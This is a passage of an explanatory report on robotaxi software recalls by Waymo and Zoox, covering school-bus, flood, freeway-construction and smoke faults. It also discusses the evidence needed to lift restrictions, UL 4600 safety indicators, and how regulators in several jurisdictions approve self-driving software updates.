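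On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal release schedule. The company validated the update, then installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The filing mentions no restriction on driving near school buses in the meantime. Waymo attributes 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault.

Incidents continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, says it is looking into events in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo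 says it has had no citations since March. A year after the hotfix, NHTSA is trying to establish whether the later incidents had a different cause from the one Waymo repaired.

### Flooded roads

The flooded-road recall began with a single event on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. A creek swept the car away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI (2026). Waymo's filing of 6 May, published by NHTSA, describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads.

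Waymo changed its maps and weather rules the same day to keep cars away from high-speed roads that might flood. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and all of them had the restrictions before the company filed the report. The final remedy was still in development.

The filing doesn't mention any statistical monitor, and a test based on crash rates could hardly have detected a problem from one event. But WPXI reports that crews had already had to pull another empty Waymo out of high water in San Antonio on 4 April. That may have happened on a slower street, outside the defect as Waymo later defined it, but reviewing it might have prompted the restriction 16 days sooner.

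Despite the restrictions, at least one Waymo stalled in deep water in Atlanta a month later, and the company paused service in six southern cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Waymo said it was adding software safeguards and limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur.

In November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco during heavy rain. One car had stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, forcing other drivers to go round it, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Stopping is safer than driving into a creek, but a car stopped in a junction creates another hazard, which a count of cars entering floodwater would miss. These reports don't show whether Waymo had completed the final remedy by December.

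### Freeway construction zones

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

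On 18 May, seven cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and on 8 June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo started installing new software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished the installation on 29 June.

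As with the floods, the filing describes people reviewing particular events and mentions no statistical alarm. The 13 entries also happened on only three days, so they are closer to three independent events than to 13.

The remedy did not stop the incidents in closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from the first Phoenix event to the last Bay Area ones. The rate per mile may still have fallen, because Waymo had meanwhile extended freeway service to Austin, and the two counts may define incidents slightly differently.

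On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from freeways, which led the company to suspend these rides in every market. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV noted the latest incidents had come after Waymo's corrective actions. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall, which Rivers says covers 4,488 vehicles. The company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes and was still working on the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

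### A recall after one event

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its cars after a single encounter with heavy smoke at a fire scene. The car stopped near the fire, then reversed with a remote worker's guidance, and firefighters put out cones that blocked two of the three through-lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) says Zoox notified the agency on 25 June 2026, looked for similar events and found none. By mid-July it had updated all 105 of its cars on public roads to detect smoke better, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*.

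In a fleet of 105 cars, the absence of similar events is weak evidence of how common the fault was. The recall was based on what could happen if a car drove into smoke where firefighters were working, which is probably the right approach for a small fleet.

### Checking the fix before lifting the restriction

While a restriction lasts, the driverless fleet collects no evidence about whether the fix works. Freeway closures caught Waymo's cars on three days out of 38 that spring, or about one day in 13. At that rate, a fix that did nothing would still have about an even chance of getting through its first nine days back on the freeway without an incident. Evidence at the 95 per cent level that the rate had fallen at all would take about 38 clean days. (The true figure is uncertain, since the 38 days begin with an incident and include some restricted driving.)

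Cars with safety drivers can collect evidence sooner if engineers send them where the fault is likely to appear. Suppose a car running the unrepaired software enters one in every 100 closures it encounters. By the 3/p rule, 300 encounters without an entry would show with 95 per cent confidence that the new software does better. Twenty cars that each encounter five closures a night would reach that number in three nights.

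If all 20 cars pass the same five closures, the engineers have still learned little about how the cars will handle other closures. It would be better to test at closures in several cities, with different signs and lighting, and to repeat the situations in which the earlier cars failed. The engineers also need to run the regression tests, since a car that now responds more cautiously to cones may brake for them even when the road is open.

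Lifting the restriction also changes the operational profile, so the developer can do it in stages, as with a new release, starting in one city or at times with little roadwork.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around one. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to specific claims in the argument. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim no longer holds, and the developer has to revise the argument, the system or the conditions of use.

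An indicator is useful because its designers have written down in advance which claim it would refute. Ordinary performance measures lack that link. If "hard stops per thousand miles" rises, engineers know that something has changed, but it isn't obvious what they should conclude.

A safety case for freeway construction zones might use four claims (the claims and indicators here are invented):

| Claim | Indicator |
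|---|---|
| The car knows about planned closures before it arrives | Share of closures missing from the map when a car reaches them |
| The car recognises cones and closure signs | Share of closures that it detects too late to avoid |
| The planner treats closed lanes as closed | Planned paths that cross a line of cones |
| A car that enters by mistake slows down and asks for help | Time from entry until it does both |

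The Phoenix cars drove past the signs for pre-planned closures, which casts doubt on the first two claims. Waymo's April measures included better awareness of closures. In May, cars drove between cones partly because of how the software ranked hazards, which concerns the third claim. A developer who treats these failures as one "construction zones" problem may fix the fault behind one claim, lift the restriction and then find that another claim fails. Waymo's June remedy addressed most of the claims, covering recognition, priorities, speed and remote assistance, but the incidents returned.

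Each of these indicators can be violated without a crash. Waymo reported no collisions in the closed lanes in October and November, so a monitor that counted only crashes would not have raised an alarm. A violated indicator can also quickly provide strong evidence against a safety claim. Suppose the safety case claims at most one entry into a closed lane per 10 million freeway miles. If the fleet has two independent entries in its first million miles, the claim is probably false, because the chance of two or more at the claimed rate is about 0.5 per cent.

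Other indicators test assumptions about the world. If the map depends on road authorities announcing closures in advance, the developer can measure what share of closures they announce. A fall in that share undermines an assumption behind the safety argument, even if the software hasn't changed.

As with release targets, a team shouldn't relax a threshold after a violation unless it has new evidence that the higher rate is acceptable. Indicators cover only the claims in the safety case. If none of those claims concerns smoke, for example, no indicator will track it, so engineers still have to review unusual individual events and add claims where they find gaps.

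### What the rules require

The legal duties differ mainly in whether a company must ask permission before changing the software or only has to report what goes wrong.

| Rules | Needs fresh approval | Needs notice or a record | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Generally nothing | Safety defects, certain crashes | The company first; NHTSA can investigate and order a recall |
| California | A wider operating domain | Incidents that the permit rules specify | The DMV, with the utilities commission for passenger services |
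| UN Regulation 156 | Updates that affect approved features | All other updates | The approval authority, after the company has classified the update |
| Great Britain | For later regulations to specify | For later regulations to specify | The transport secretary |
| China | Updates to automated driving at level 3 or above | Other updates | The industry ministry |

NHTSA doesn't approve vehicle systems in advance, and manufacturers certify for themselves that they meet its standards, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) explains. A company that decides it has a safety defect must report it within five working days. Waymo's board decided on the flood recall on Friday 24 April 2026, and the company filed its report on 1 May, the fifth working day, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto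 a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The five days run from the company's decision, which can come long after the event. In the school-bus case, Waymo finished installing the fix 15 days before it decided to hold a recall.

Since 2021, a standing NHTSA order has also required companies to report serious crashes. There is no federal test of how well an automated system drives, though Transport Topics reports that the agency hopes to complete competency standards before the current presidential term ends.

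California requires more. The DMV decides whether autonomous vehicles may use public roads, and a developer's application must state the operational design domain, according to a letter from the state's utilities commission (CPUC, 2026). The DMV approved a larger domain for Waymo in November 2025, and Waymo then asked the commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. These approvals cover where the cars may drive and how the company looks after passengers, but they don't amount to an inspection of each software release. When the DMV imposes a restriction, however, the company must satisfy the DMV before the restriction ends. To end the freeway ban, CBS News reports, the company must provide evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

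UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to all kinds of vehicles. A manufacturer needs an audited software update management system, which is a set of procedures for tracking versions, checking compatibility and judging whether an update affects anything the authorities have approved. The system's certificate lasts up to three years. If an update affects an approved feature, the manufacturer has to seek an extension or a new approval. Otherwise it records the update and its reasoning. The regulation applies in the European Union and other places that have adopted it, but neither the United States nor China belongs to the agreement behind it.

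A newer UN regulation covers automated driving systems themselves, and its drafters aimed for a vote in the UN's vehicle-regulation forum in June 2026. The draft combines a safety-management audit of the company, a review of its safety case, and tests with a duty to monitor vehicles in service and report problems. It would therefore join approval before release to the monitoring described in earlier sections. A vote in the forum doesn't bind every country, because governments still have to apply the regulation.

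In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise self-driving vehicles, and later vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A named company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The Act requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general, but leaves most of the detail on updates to later regulations. Ministers said in 2025 that they plan to start the full system in the second half of 2027.

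China's rules distinguish most sharply between kinds of update. Since 2022, manufacturers have had to file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry, and they must submit more evidence than a simple filing requires if an update changes a vehicle's approved technical characteristics. The ministry must approve any update to automated driving at level 3 or above, where the system drives without constant human supervision. If an update removes a safety defect, the manufacturer must also file it as a recall with the market regulator. A mandatory national standard, GB 44496-2024, has required an update management system for new vehicle types since January 2026. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the cities where they operate.

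A developer that follows UL 4600 has to identify which parts of its safety case a change affects and update them, but the standard doesn't require it to get a regulator's approval before releasing the software.

### Approving the process or approving each release

A regulator could approve the company's process for making updates and then let it release software without asking for approval each time. The main argument for this is speed. A regulator can't collect evidence about rare crashes any faster than the company can, so in reviewing each release it would mostly reread the company's own tests. During the review, the old software would stay on the road with its known faults. Waymo's school-bus fault led to 12 citations in 51 days. At that rate, Waymo would have received about 13 more during an eight-week review of the hotfix, unless it had kept its cars away from school buses.

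However, approving a process doesn't show that any particular release is safe. Waymo's 20 August release went out with the fault despite the company's elaborate review, and incidents continued after both the school-bus and freeway remedies. A company also loses money while a restriction lasts, so it has a reason to be optimistic about its own fix. An outside reviewer doesn't have that reason, and could ask for evidence that the company would prefer not to wait for.

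The definition of a significant release matters a great deal. If the company decides, it may overlook the most dangerous updates because they look routine. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, a routine kind of change, and the feature that went wrong was an old one. Probably nobody would have marked the update as a change to behaviour around school buses. If the regulator reviews every update to the driving software, as China's rule for level 3 and above implies, it has to review nearly every release, and the reviews may become slow or superficial.

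It seems better to require regulatory approval where a delay does the least harm. Expanding into a new domain can usually wait. So can lifting a restriction after a fault has recurred, because the cars aren't exposed to the fault while the regulator reads the evidence. Waymo lifted a self-imposed freeway restriction in June, but it now has to convince the DMV to lift the restriction on California's freeways. Routine releases could go out under an approved process with regular audits, and an urgent fix could go out immediately if the regulator could review it afterwards and restrict the fleet again.
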